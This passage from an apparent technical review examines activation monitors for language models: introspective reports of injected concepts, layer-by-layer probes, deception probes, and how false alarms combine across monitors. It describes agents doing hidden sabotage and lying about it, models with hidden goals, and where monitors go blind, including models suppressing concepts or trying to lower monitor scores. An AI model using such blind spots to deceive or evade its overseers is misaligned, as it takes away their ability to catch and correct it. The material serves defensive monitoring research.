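The signal loss near the output is more consistent than the effect of prompts, and all three models show it. According to Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald also found higher odds of "yes" in intermediate layers than in late ones in Qwen3-235B and Llama-3.1-405B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues suggest that post-training may discourage claims of self-awareness, that such claims may be rare in the original training text, or that the model may default to "no" on unfamiliar questions. They did not test these explanations.

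### How Gemma arrives at "yes" or "no"

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced the decision to report an injection in Gemma3-27B, which has 62 layers. They used 500 concepts and the original test, in which the steering stays on while the model answers. With injections at layer 37 (60% depth), Gemma reported an injection in about 39% of trials and in none of the clean runs. The rate for individual concepts ranged from 100% for "garlic" to 0% for "silk".

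The researchers measured naming separately from detection by starting the model's answer with a claim that it had detected a thought, then letting the model complete it. Detection was best with injections in the middle layers, but naming improved towards the late layers, as it had in Qwen3-235B.

To find out which layers the "yes" depends on, the researchers replaced the output of one MLP block at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the block at layer 45 (73% depth) had the largest effect, reducing detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. This block was also the only component that clearly raised detection when its output was copied from an injected run into a clean one. Layer 45 also mattered most after injections at layer 29. The depth at which this signal forms therefore seems to depend more on the model than on the injection layer, at least for these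 two injection layers.

The team then split the MLP outputs into features with transcoders, which are trained to approximate MLP blocks using only a few features at a time. They found two kinds of features that contribute to detection. Gate features, which lie mostly in layers 45–61, are active when nothing unusual has happened and push the answer towards "no". Evidence carriers, which are most common just after the injection layer, respond more strongly as the injection grows and make the gate features less active.

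A simplified example shows why detection needs both. Let x be the size of an injection along some direction, where a negative x means the opposite direction. One carrier computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the gate computes 10 minus their sum, with a minimum of 0. The gate is at 10 when x = 0 and falls to 2 when x is either 8 or −8. A single "yes" direction would respond to only one of these injections. In Gemma, both a vector and its opposite triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs of easily detected concepts, which a single "yes" direction can't explain.

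| Intervention in Gemma | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| Return up to 200 gates to their values without an injection | falls from 39.5% to 10.1% |
| Copy gate values from injected runs into clean runs | up to 25.1% |
| Return 441,000 evidence carriers to their values without an injection | falls from 38.6% to 13.8% |
| Copy evidence carriers from injected runs into clean runs | about 10.5% |

The first intervention switched the gates back on, so Gemma usually answered "no". But when the researchers supplied a claim of detection, Gemma named the right concept in 46.2% of trials, compared with 57.7% before the intervention. This is the clearest evidence that a model can answer "no" and still contain usable information about the injection, because the researchers caused the denial and then tested for the information.

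Gates could plausibly explain why Qwen loses the detection signal in its last layers, but nobody has shown that Qwen has the same features. Reading the gates directly would also miss some injections, because the concepts that Gemma rarely reports reduce the gates' activation less.

### What post-training adds and suppresses

The base version of Gemma, before post-training, reported an injection in 42.3% of clean runs and about 40% of injected ones, so its reports could not be used to detect injections. Macar and colleagues traced more precisely when detection emerges in OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published checkpoints from each training stage. After ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, the model still made more false reports than correct ones. Its reports became informative only after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two answers.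 Even then, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points higher than the false positive rate.

When the researchers ran this kind of training themselves, the comparison between better and worse answers was essential. After training on 5,000 pairs, detection was 14.4 points above the false positive rate. Randomly swapping the better and worse answers reduced that gap to 0.6 points, and training only on the better answers left detection 13.5 points below the false positive rate.

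Post-training also suppresses some correct reports. When Macar and colleagues removed Gemma's refusal direction, which is associated with declining requests, detection at a weaker injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. The gates still worked without it, so refusal and the gates seem to be partly separate causes of the model's denials.

A false positive rate of 7.3% would be far too high for routine monitoring, where injections are rare. Removing the refusal direction also makes a model more willing to comply with harmful requests, so an overseer would want to remove it only in a separate copy.

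In a second method, the researchers trained a single vector and added it permanently to the MLP output at layer 29. On 100 concepts outside the training set, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The vector also helped when the injection came after layer 29, which suggests that it lowers a general threshold for reporting. It contains a direction that promotes "yes", but a push towards "yes" alone would also have produced false reports in clean runs.

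The zero depends on the test's wording. Macar and colleagues numbered their trials from 1 to 10. When they called a trial "Trial 30" instead, Gemma reliably reported an injected thought about apples.

### Attention heads that carry the report

No single attention head mattered much in Gemma3-27B, but attention plays a larger role when the injection affects only earlier tokens. Zou and colleagues asked three smaller models which of ten tokens had received an injection and found two groups of heads that affect the answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 "gate heads" in layers 13–16 influence whether the model reports any position, and a "router head" at layer 17 helps select which position it reports.

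Zou and colleagues tested the division between gate heads and router heads by copying their outputs between runs. When they combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one token with router-head outputs from an injection at another, the models named the router heads' token in 38–40% of trials and the gate heads' token in only 3–5%. When they reset the gate heads to their values from a clean run, the models answered "none" much more often, even if the router heads still supplied a location. The researchers suggest monitoring the gate heads to tell whether a model has registered steering. These heads are around the middle of the network, much earlier than Qwen's peak at layers 58–62, but the two tasks are too different to compare the depths directly.

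Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that relay J-lens content between tokens. For each head in the workspace layers, they measured how strongly it amplifies J-lens directions and whether it copies them without confusing one word with another. They used the term "broadcast heads" for those in the top 1% on both measures. Most of these heads are in the first half of the workspace.

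Disabling these heads reduced the rate at which Sonnet reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while disabling random heads from the same layers did not reduce it. The effect was fairly specific: in ordinary text, the model's top prediction for the next token changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But the test appears to give the model the claim that it has detected a thought, so it measures whether the model can name the concept and provides little evidence about whether it would report an injection unprompted. An overseer who reads the activations at the tokens where the concept was injected might still find it, even when the heads that carry it to the answer are disabled.

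### Why a denial is weak evidence

An injection has to pass several steps before it produces a correct report:

1. It changes the activations at some tokens.
2. Attention carries information about the change to the answer position, unless the injection is still active there.
3. Enough features respond to raise the score for "yes".
4. The increase survives the last layers.
5. The model samples "yes" from the resulting probabilities.

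A "no" can result from a failure at any step. If the failure came at step 4 or 5, a detection signal had already formed inside the model. A monitor that reads only the answer needs all five steps to succeed, one that reads the output probabilities needs the first four, and one at layers 58–62 of Qwen needs only the first three. A low detection rate for one monitor doesn't establish a low rate for the others. Lindsey's success rate of about 20% in Claude may therefore understate how often an injection leaves a readable signal inside the model.

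Monitoring the late layers still requires asking the model whether it detects an injection, because Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found the signal at the position where the model was about to answer that question. To leave the original conversation unchanged, an overseer could copy it, add the question to the copy, read the activations at the answer position and discard the copy. The overseer would need to set an alarm threshold using clean conversations with the same prompt, because the signal for "yes" also rises without an injection.

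### Injected concepts and natural states

All of these results concern vectors that researchers injected, and a plan or false belief that the model forms itself may behave differently. Gemma's evidence carriers respond to unusual changes in the activations, but a model's own plan develops from the context and may not cause such changes. Even some injected concepts seem not to register as unusual. After an injection of "irony", Gemma denied detecting anything but added that the question made it feel like a character in a philosophical joke, so the concept had influenced the answer without being reported.

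Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested a more natural state by having a different version of Qwen, fine-tuned on insecure code and broadly misaligned as a result, process the first exchange. The original model then continued from the stored keys and values. The swap made "yes" only 0.8 percentage points more likely on questions about detection, but 11.9 points more likely on ambiguous questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The earlier blog post presented a similar result as successful detection, but the paper doesn't.

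Training a model to report injections may not help it report naturally occurring states either. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma mentions a hint in its written reasoning when the hint has changed its answer. On difficult science questions, adding the trained vector reduced how often it did so from 44.6% to 19.4%. Gemma also recognised fewer of the replies that someone else had written in its name, with the rate falling from 36.3% to 16.1%. The vector roughly halved the length of the written reasoning, which could explain part of the first decline because shorter reasoning has less room to mention a hint.

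## What no choice of layer makes visible

A layer sweep can find a signal only if some layer holds it in a form the tool can read. If a probe or a lens fails at every layer, the cause may be the model's training, the tool itself or the tokens it reads. Or the model may never have formed the judgement the overseer is looking for.

### Signals that are weak at every depth

Suppose an overseer wants a warning when a model is about to make a mistake. The output already gives a clue, because a model that assigns 20% to its best guess is wrong more often than one that assigns 95%. A probe is worth adding only if it also catches confident mistakes. To test this, a researcher can correlate the probe's score p with the model's loss l, which is high when the model gave the correct next token a low probability, while controlling for the output's uncertainty u:

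r = (ρ_pl − ρ_pu ρ_lu) / √((1 − ρ_pu²)(1 − ρ_lu²))

If ρ_pl = 0.5, ρ_pu = 0.6 and ρ_lu = 0.7, then r is only 0.14. Most of this probe's apparent performance comes from uncertainty that is already visible in the output.

In the smallest GPT-2 model, a linear probe's correlation with the loss falls from 0.514 to 0.289 after controlling for confidence. Across 14 models, the same control removes 60% of the correlation on average. A stricter control also removes whatever a small network can predict from the final layer's activations, leaving a correlation of about 0.14 in GPT-2.

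How much survives depends on the model. The table shows the correlation at each model's best layer.

| Model | Layers, attention heads per layer | After controlling for confidence | After the stricter control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 16, 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24, 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16, 32 | 0.286 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28, 24 | 0.091 | 0.031 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32, 32 | 0.093 | −0.002 |
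| Mistral 7B | 32, 32 | 0.313 | 0.156 |

Moving the probe to another layer doesn't raise the weak models' scores much. Pythia-1.4B's score stays near 0.10 at every depth, and no layer of Llama 3.1 8B exceeds 0.12. Small nonlinear probes only slightly raised the scores of the weak models they were tried on.

The Pythia models share their training data and tokenizer, and the only two sizes that lost the signal are the two with 24 layers and 16 heads. This suggests that architecture matters, but two sizes out of eight are weak evidence, and they can't separate the effect of depth from that of the number of heads. Architecture also can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length. Training matters too. Pythia-1.4B had a correlation of 0.314 after 1,000 training steps and lost most of it later, while its predictions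 kept improving.

Losing this signal matters less in practice than the table suggests, because the probe adds only a little to a confidence monitor even in the models that keep the signal. If the probe and the monitor each flag 10% of tokens, the errors that only the probe catches make up 11.4% of all errors in Mistral and 9.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. An error here is any token with a loss above the median. Replacing the probe's flags with random ones would still catch about 8%, according to a calculation for GPT-2.

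The result also covers only one target, and results for other targets may differ. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probe worked well on one unfamiliar dataset in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models that scored worst here. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports an AUROC of up to 0.98 in Llama 3.3 70B for separating answers that match the model's default belief from answers that contradict it. The probe's training data also matter. In Qwen2.5-7B, a probe for decision quality scored 0.255 when trained on Wikipedia text and −0.029 when trained on web text. A flat curve is therefore a reason to try other training data before concluding that the model lacks the information.

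Controlling for what is already visible is useful for other targets too. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) compares three monitors for AI agents: one uses only the visible history, one uses activations, and one uses both. Suppose the first two each have an AUROC of 0.90. If the combined monitor also scores 0.90, the probe has probably found only what the text already showed, whichever layer it reads. If the combined monitor scores 0.95, the activations added new information.

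### Skills that bypass reportable content

A model can use information that never appears in the J-lens, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it broke lines at the right column. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar result for grammar. In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When the model only had to predict that word, it chose "unacceptable", and neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the lens. When it had to name the part of speech, related words appeared in the lens at three positions in the same passage.

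To find out how much the model can do without this content, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the direction for any word among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would disrupt its reasoning and not just prevent it from saying the answer. They tested Sonnet 4.5 this way on fourteen tasks.

| Almost unaffected by the strongest removal | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
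|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Trivia questions without options |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Questions that need two steps of recall |
| Classifying sentiment | Summarising and translating |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Completing analogies |
| Picking the odd one out | Decoding a simple cipher, writing sonnets |

Both columns include tests of factual knowledge, so the division is not simply between knowledge and reasoning. The tasks in the left column mostly require choosing or finding an answer, while those in the right column require producing one. Producing text gives the removal more chances to cause an error, which might explain part of the difference. But school mathematics held up better when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, even though the written solutions are much longer. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that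 writing down the steps saves the model from holding them in its J-space.

A model could therefore classify a message, or detect a change of language, without depending on anything the J-lens shows a monitor. A harmful habit that training has made routine might work the same way, but these experiments didn't include one. Harmful plans that require several steps of unspoken reasoning are more likely to be visible. In two-step factual questions, Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representation of the unspoken intermediate step into a J-space part, with about 10–15% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part for that of another concept changed the answer to match in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but only 6% when they held the J-space fixed.

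The evidence for routine processing has two weaknesses. The experiment removed only ten directions per token, so the tasks the model could still do may have used weaker directions that remained. The J-lens can also miss a concept if the model stores it along a different direction from the matching word. Gurnee and colleagues raise this possibility for small numbers, where swapping J-lens directions often failed to change the answer.

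A probe may still work in these cases. If it succeeds where the lens shows nothing relevant at any layer, the blind spot is a limitation of the lens.

### Properties the model has not represented

Some failures can't be detected from any layer, because the activations in a forward pass depend only on the model's weights and the text it has read. Suppose an agent reads in a log that a backup succeeded and repeats this to its user. If the text is identical whether the log is right or wrong, the activations are identical too, at every layer and token. Any detector that reads only those activations has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 for distinguishing the true report from the false one, so telling them apart requires checking the backup itself.

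This also affects how researchers should label their data. As *AgentDecept* (2026) points out, whether a report is deceptive depends on what the agent observed, how it represented this, and the context. The agent with the faulty log made a false report but didn't lie. A researcher who labels every false report as deception would train the probe to find a difference that isn't there.

In other cases, the text contains everything needed for a conclusion that the model hasn't drawn. For example, the digits of a long number in a prompt may be easy to read from the activations even though no layer represents whether the number is prime. A sufficiently powerful probe could compute the answer from the digits, but its success would not show whether the model had done so.

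Beliefs are the most worrying example for safety. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) compared two small models with almost the same hostile behaviour, one meant to represent that behaviour as harmful and the other as justified. A probe for deceptive intent in layers 16–21 of Mistral 7B flagged the first model in 96% of cases and the second in only 21%, less often than an honest baseline (33%).

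Moving this probe to another layer would not have fixed the problem. In layers 10–15, it flagged the convinced model in 67% of cases and the honest one in 83%. From layer 22 onwards, the figures were 60% and 48%. A probe that flags an honest model this often is a poor alarm, so its failure is weak evidence about better probes. The task was also a toy one, and whether a model of this size believes anything about its conduct is a matter of interpretation.

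Haralambiev also offers a proof that no efficient probe can detect such a model if the inputs that trigger its behaviour are as hard to predict as the output of a pseudorandom function. The argument seems right for a detector that sees only the prompt, but less convincing for one that reads activations. A model that acts on a trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and the result may be easy to read from its activations even if no outside observer could have predicted it.

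Even without the proof, deception probes have a narrower limit. A deception probe is meant to detect a difference between what a model represents as true or acceptable and what it says or does. Without that difference, the probe has nothing to detect, however harmful the behaviour. To test for this, a researcher needs models that behave alike but differ in what they represent, because a test set made up only of lies would never expose the blind spot.

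### How far models can change their own activations

Activations can also change because someone asks the model to change them. Lindsey tested this by telling a model to write out a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word. Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, ran a version of the test on 25 open models with 4 to 744 billion parameters. They measured how strongly the copied sentence's activations pointed along the concept's direction and compared the result with runs that had no such instruction:

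d′ = (average with the instruction − average without it) / standard deviation without it

If the uninstructed runs average 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and the instructed runs average 30, then d′ is 10.

In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of "think about" rose sharply in the second half of the network and peaked at a d′ of 6.1 at about 90% depth. The model could also adjust the strength of a concept on a scale from 1 to 4, but mainly in the second half. Other models' d′ at their best layers ranged from 0.8 in GPT-OSS-20B to 16.1 in GLM-4.6V. Model size didn't predict the result, and Llama 3.1 8B had the highest overall score for control.

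The instruction "Do not think about" had a much smaller effect. It usually left the concept about as strong as if nobody had mentioned it, and the largest reduction below that level was a d′ of 1.45. When the prompt named a single layer at which to think about the concept, no model concentrated it there.

The strength of the instructed concept also varied with token position. On average across 20 models, it was strongest at punctuation marks and at words like "the". Kowalski and colleagues suggest that the model needs less of the activation to reproduce these tokens correctly, which leaves more room for other content. A monitor that reads only nouns and verbs would pick up a weaker signal at the same layer.

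These results don't show that a model can use a concept and conceal it at the same time. Copying a sentence about a bus doesn't require the concept of bread, so the model can leave bread out and still do the task equally well. Existing monitors mostly failed to detect the concept after the "do not think" instruction, but that may be because there was little left to detect.

Researchers also disagree about how completely such an instruction works. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that a suppressed concept was harder to recover than one the prompt only mentioned, but far easier than one that was absent. Gurnee and colleagues found that a concept Claude had been told to ignore sometimes appeared in the J-lens, but almost never did without the instruction. Their results depended on wording, and mentioning a concept could activate it almost as strongly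 as an instruction to focus on it. Some of what looks like deliberate control may therefore be a simple response to words in the prompt. The effect appears even in a model with 270 million parameters, which also suggests a simple mechanism.

### Changing a score without changing the words

A harder test gives the model a score computed from its activations and asks it to raise that score. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) introduced a version of this test, borrowed from neurofeedback experiments on people, and concluded that models can control some of their activations. In *In-Context Neurofeedback*, Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) objected that a model might succeed just by choosing suitable words. If the high-scoring examples it sees are all about kindness, the model can raise its score by writing another kind sentence, without any access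 to its activations.

They therefore made four models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns and told them only the score. They used probes for sentiment, morality and truth at five depths, from the first layer to the last. They made 120 comparisons, half using the models' activations and half using the models' own judgements of the sentence. Of these, 45 showed a significant effect in the expected direction. All the effects were small, at less than half a standard deviation.

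*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok et al., 2026) tested the objection. When Gemma-4-31B could write its own sentences, it moved its scores by 24 points on a 100-point scale. But other models' scores moved by similar amounts when they read those sentences, so Gemma didn't need special access to its own activations. When the sentence was fixed, only three of ten models showed any control.

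| What the model has to do | Where researchers read the activations | Size of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Think about a named concept | every recorded layer of Gemma 3 27B | d′ of 6.1, at about 90% depth |
| Not think about it | best layer in each of 25 models | d′ of at most 1.45 below baseline |
| Think about it at one named layer only | the named layer | d′ of at most 0.05 |
| Raise an unexplained score, fixed sentence | 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% depth | less than 0.5 standard deviations |
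| Raise or lower a score, fixed sentence | mostly 33% and 66% depth | up to 1.8 points out of 100 |

The large effects come from naming a concept in the prompt, where the model can pick it up directly. When the model has to discover what the score measures, it has very little control over the score at any depth tested. Baldelli and colleagues also tested eight models with monitors for deception and five other concepts. Averaged over the monitors, none of the models lowered the score as instructed, and one raised it slightly. Larger models might do better.

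The same experiment had a more ordinary but much larger problem. As the conversation grew longer, the monitors' scores for one unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points, even when the feedback was random. A threshold set on short conversations could therefore fail on long ones even if the model made no attempt at control. Training can also make activation monitors less reliable.

### Telling the causes apart

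These failures can all produce a low score, but they respond differently when a researcher changes one part of the test.

| Kind of blind spot | How it shows in a test |
|---|---|
| Depth | The same method detects a planted signal at some layers and misses it at others. |
| Content the tool can't express | A lens fails at every layer, but a probe succeeds or the model can answer a direct question. |
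| Content the model hasn't represented | Every tool fails at every layer, and the model can't answer a direct question either. |
| Position | The probe fails on the tokens it normally reads but succeeds on others at the same layer. |
| Training | The same procedure works on an earlier checkpoint or a similar model, but at no layer of this one. |

Only the first of these causes is a reason to move the monitor to another layer. The causes can occur together, and asking the model directly can mislead. The question may prompt the model to work out something it hadn't represented before, or the model may deny having information it does hold, as Gemma did with injected concepts.

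We can rarely prove that a model hasn't represented something. The faulty log is one of the exceptions, because the activations are the same whether or not the backup succeeded.

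## Choosing and testing the layers for a monitor

The best depth for a monitor depends on the tool. The table summarises the depths at which each of the five tools has worked so far. For the first four, depth means the layer the tool reads. For self-report, it means the layer where researchers injected a concept, because the model's answer always comes from the last layer. "Supported" means that the experiments largely agree, "contested" that they conflict or have another plausible explanation, and "untested" that there is little or no direct evidence.

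| Depth | Lens | Probe | Describer | Anomaly detector | Self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early (0–33%) | Supported: mostly noise | Contested: good scores may reflect vocabulary | Contested: worse on average, but clearer for some secret words | Contested: jailbreaks stand out, perhaps only through odd tokens | Contested: some models notice or locate injections, others just lean towards "yes" |
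| Middle (33–67%) | Supported: the J-lens shows unspoken steps | Supported: often tracks the truth when the answer is false | Supported: finds general content and, in one audit, a hidden motive | Supported: catches some backdoors and misses others | Supported: a few models notice injections, at modest rates |
| Late (67–92%) | Supported: the logit lens works too | Contested: high scores, but may track the answer | Supported for general content, contested for secrets | Supported: best average for backdoors | Contested: naming improves while detection often falls |
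| Final (92–100%) | Supported: next token only | Supported: usable, but usually below the best layer | Untested | Contested: backdoors trained to hide can evade it | Untested |

The layer boundaries are approximate, and much of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 100 billion parameters and from signals that researchers planted. The middle layers have the most support, so they are a reasonable place for a first monitor. But no tool has strong evidence behind it at every depth, and the table can't replace tests on the deployed model.

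### A placement procedure

1. Write down what the monitor must catch, in which text, and how many false alarms the reviewers can handle. "Deception" is too broad to label. "The agent says it changed nothing else, although it did" is specific enough.
2. Map the model's depth. On a few hundred ordinary prompts, record the length of the residual stream at every layer, the depth where a lens begins to return sensible words, and the depth where the next token takes over.
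3. Shortlist three to six layers. A single-layer sweep supplies most of the candidates: the earliest layer that scores well and one from each separate peak. Add the layer halfway through as a default, and drop any layer that does no better than a classifier that sees only the words.
4. Test the shortlist on unfamiliar data. Include cases where the model's answer contradicts what it represents as true, and inputs much longer than the training examples. Compare recall at the false positive rate that the monitor will use.
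5. Inject known signals at several depths and record which monitors catch each one.
6. Set the thresholds of all the monitors together, using normal data that played no part in training them or choosing their layers.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 whenever the model's weights change.

Suppose a company runs a coding agent with 64 layers and wants to catch harmful requests, sabotage that the agent lies about, and hidden triggers that nobody has thought of. It shortlists three monitors: a probe at layer 32 for harmful requests, a deception probe that reads layers 19, 27, 35, 43, 51 and 58, and an anomaly detector that reads all 64 layers.

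For step 5, the company injects vectors at layers 8, 24, 40, 56 and 62. Within one forward pass, the request probe can't respond to the last three injections, and the deception probe can't respond to the one at layer 62. Only the anomaly detector could catch all five. The test measures whether each monitor catches the injections it could detect. A monitor may still miss some of these, because a signal injected at layer 8 may have faded or changed direction by layer 32.

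The injections need the same strength relative to the residual stream at each depth, or the later ones will be weaker. The company should also build the vectors from examples that weren't used to train the probes. If it injects the direction that a probe reads, at the layer where the probe reads it, the probe will respond whether or not it detects anything real. Signals planted by fine-tuning, such as secret words or backdoors, are a useful second test because the model's own plans may not resemble an injected vector.

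The same test applies to the other tools. A company that uses a describer can check whether a multilayer NLA recovers early signals that a single-layer one misses. If it asks the model about tampering, it should read the activations several layers before the end, because Qwen loses most of its detection signal in the last few layers.

### Probes that read six depths

A monitor that reads several layers avoids the need to pick one. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on layers at 30%, 42%, 55%, 67%, 80% and 90% of the model's depth. Their training set contains 163,016 conversations, half of which end with the assistant saying something it has the information to recognise as false.

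To monitor an agent, the researchers append a question after each of its actions, such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They fill in the answer "No." in one copy of the conversation and "Yes." in another, and subtract the probe's scores:

contrast = score("No.") − score("Yes.")

If the probe gives "No." a 0.9 chance of being a falsehood and "Yes." a 0.2 chance, the contrast is 0.7. A conversation about crime might raise both scores by 0.05, but the contrast would stay the same.

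They compared four ways to combine the six layers. The last column gives the results for one agent, the open model Kimi K3, in SHADE-Arena. SHADE-Arena is a set of test scenarios in which some agents pursue a hidden side task.

| Probe | How it combines the layers | Tokens it reads | AUROC on Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearEnsemble | averages six linear probes | the last one | 0.89 |
| MLPEnsemble | averages six small neural networks | the last one | 0.94 |
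| EFC | joins the six activations into one long vector | the final question and answer | 0.98 |
| Axial | uses attention across tokens and across layers | the final question and answer | 0.98 |

Averaging can hide a signal that only one layer shows. If one probe gives a score of 0.9 and the other five give 0.1, the average is only 0.23. A probe that reads the layers jointly can learn to rely on the informative one. But the two joint probes also read more tokens, so the table can't show how much of their advantage comes from reading layers jointly and how much from the extra tokens. In the other large models, the four probes were within 0.05 of each other. In one of them, Nemotron-3 Ultra, the simple LinearEnsemble caught the most sabotage at a 1% false positive rate.

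The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in SHADE-Arena, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The difference was much larger at a 1% false positive rate. With Qwen3.5-397B as the agent, the EFC probe's detection rate on steps after the sabotage began was 25 to 28 percentage points higher than that of a text monitor based on Kimi K3.

Several features of the test favour the probes. The text monitors couldn't see the system prompt, but activations can carry information from it. That advantage can't explain the whole result, because the normal cases included steps from the same runs before the sabotage began. The researchers also set each threshold on the same normal steps they used for testing. Finally, they told the agents to commit sabotage, and an agent that decides to do it by itself may look different.

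The probes also worked on some lies that the text doesn't reveal. The researchers trained one model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. A probe separated its false denials from its true denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. Across eight models with hidden goals, however, the axial probe did no better than a much simpler score, the difference between the model's log-probabilities for admitting and denying a lie. The median AUROC was 0.908 for the probe and 0.913 for the score, which is easy to compute and can serve as a baseline for any deception monitor that relies on questioning the model.

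All four probes read all six depths, so it is unclear how much using six depths helped. The researchers had a rule for dropping any layer whose probe barely learned, with a training loss of 0.6 or more (guessing gives 0.69). The highest loss was 0.51, so they dropped no layers, and falsehoods were at least partly readable from 30% to 90% depth. On held-out conversations from the same dataset, the six linear probes had an average AUROC of 0.925 in Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 0.998 for the axial probe. That average doesn't show how good the best layer was, but training the axial probe on one layer at a time, with the same tokens, would show how much it gains from reading all six.

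### One layer against several

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *ForeSight*. Their monitor, also called ForeSight, reads the activations just after the model has generated its first token and predicts whether the full response will be harmful. At each layer, a linear classifier selects the most useful dimensions. ForeSight then groups dimensions that behave alike, averages each group and gives more weight to layers that did well on validation data. A small neural network uses the result to make the prediction.

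The table shows averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1-8B. F1 combines recall with precision (the share of flags that are correct), and a perfect score is 100.

| Monitor | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ForeSight, several layers | 73.13 | 76.94% |
| Probe on the last layer | 60.90 | 71.50% |
| Probe on the "best" single layer | 59.90 | 70.94% |

ForeSight's lead of 12 to 13 points in F1 comes partly from the extra layers and partly from selecting and grouping the dimensions. On one of the five datasets, a classifier that used the full activations from several layers scored about five points below ForeSight.

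The choice of a single layer also hardly mattered here, since the "best" layer scored just one point below the last one. It couldn't have scored lower if Wang and colleagues had picked it separately for each dataset by its test score. They may have picked it on validation data, but the paper doesn't say. Each dataset had only 408 to 792 labelled responses before they split it into training and test sets, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. The last layer may have done so well on this task because whether a response will be harmful depends on what the model is about to write, which the last layers represent most directly.

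A company that gets a flat result like this, on unfamiliar data as well, can choose a layer for other reasons, such as speed.

### What Google does for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Every probe in the paper reads a single layer, halfway through the model. The researchers don't compare layers, and they list as a limitation that they didn't compare their probes with ones that read every layer.

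They put much more work into how a probe combines tokens. They tested probes on inputs of up to about a million tokens, where a harmful request may take up only a tiny part. Suppose 100 consecutive tokens out of 900,000 each score 10 and the rest score 0. The average is about 0.001, too low to exceed any useful threshold. A probe that takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens would still score the input 10.

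| Probe, all at the same layer | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long normal inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The share of long attacks missed fell from 99% to 3% without any change of layer. Training on long inputs worked slightly better but made training 22 times as expensive. These results show that a layer sweep with a poor way of combining tokens could reject a good layer. Depth may still matter, since nobody varied it.

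The ten-token probe, which the researchers selected for further tests, still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model that reads the same text, so the researchers also combined the two, using the probe for clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash for uncertain ones. When about 8% of cases went to Gemini, the error was lower than for either alone, though the error bars are wide.

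The second stage can be a larger probe instead of a language model. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) use one in *D²-Monitor*, which monitors diffusion language models. These models write by refining a whole text over many steps. The first probe passes a case to the larger one if its score repeatedly lands near the threshold during those steps. On data like the training set, this method beat the strongest alternative by 1.4 to 3.5 points of F1. Liu and colleagues warn that an attacker could craft inputs that the first probe misclassifies with scores far from the threshold, so they would never reach the second probe.

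### Thresholds for three monitors

The company with the 64-layer agent now has to set three thresholds. If each monitor flags 1% of normal cases and the false alarms are independent, the share that sets off at least one alarm is

1 − 0.99³ = 2.97%

On a million normal cases, that is 29,700 false alarms instead of 10,000. To keep the total at 1%, each monitor may flag only

1 − 0.99^(1/3) ≈ 0.33%

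In practice, false alarms probably overlap, because a strange but harmless prompt can trigger several monitors at once. The more they overlap, the less strict each monitor's threshold has to be.

| Overlap between false alarms | Total at 1% each | Rate each for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| None: no case sets off two monitors | 3.00% | 0.33% |
| Independent | 2.97% | 0.33% |
| Half of each monitor's alarms are common to all three, half are its own | 2.00% | 0.50% |
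| Complete: the same cases set off all three | 1.00% | 1.00% |

Overlap is less desirable on harmful cases. If each of three monitors catches 60% of them and the misses are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.4³, or 93.6%. If they all miss the same cases, together they still catch only 60%. Two probes trained on the same data at neighbouring layers will probably overlap heavily on both normal and harmful cases. Different tools may overlap less, which is a reason to pair a probe with an anomaly detector instead of another probe. The company has to measure overlap separately on normal and harmful cases, since one doesn't determine the other.

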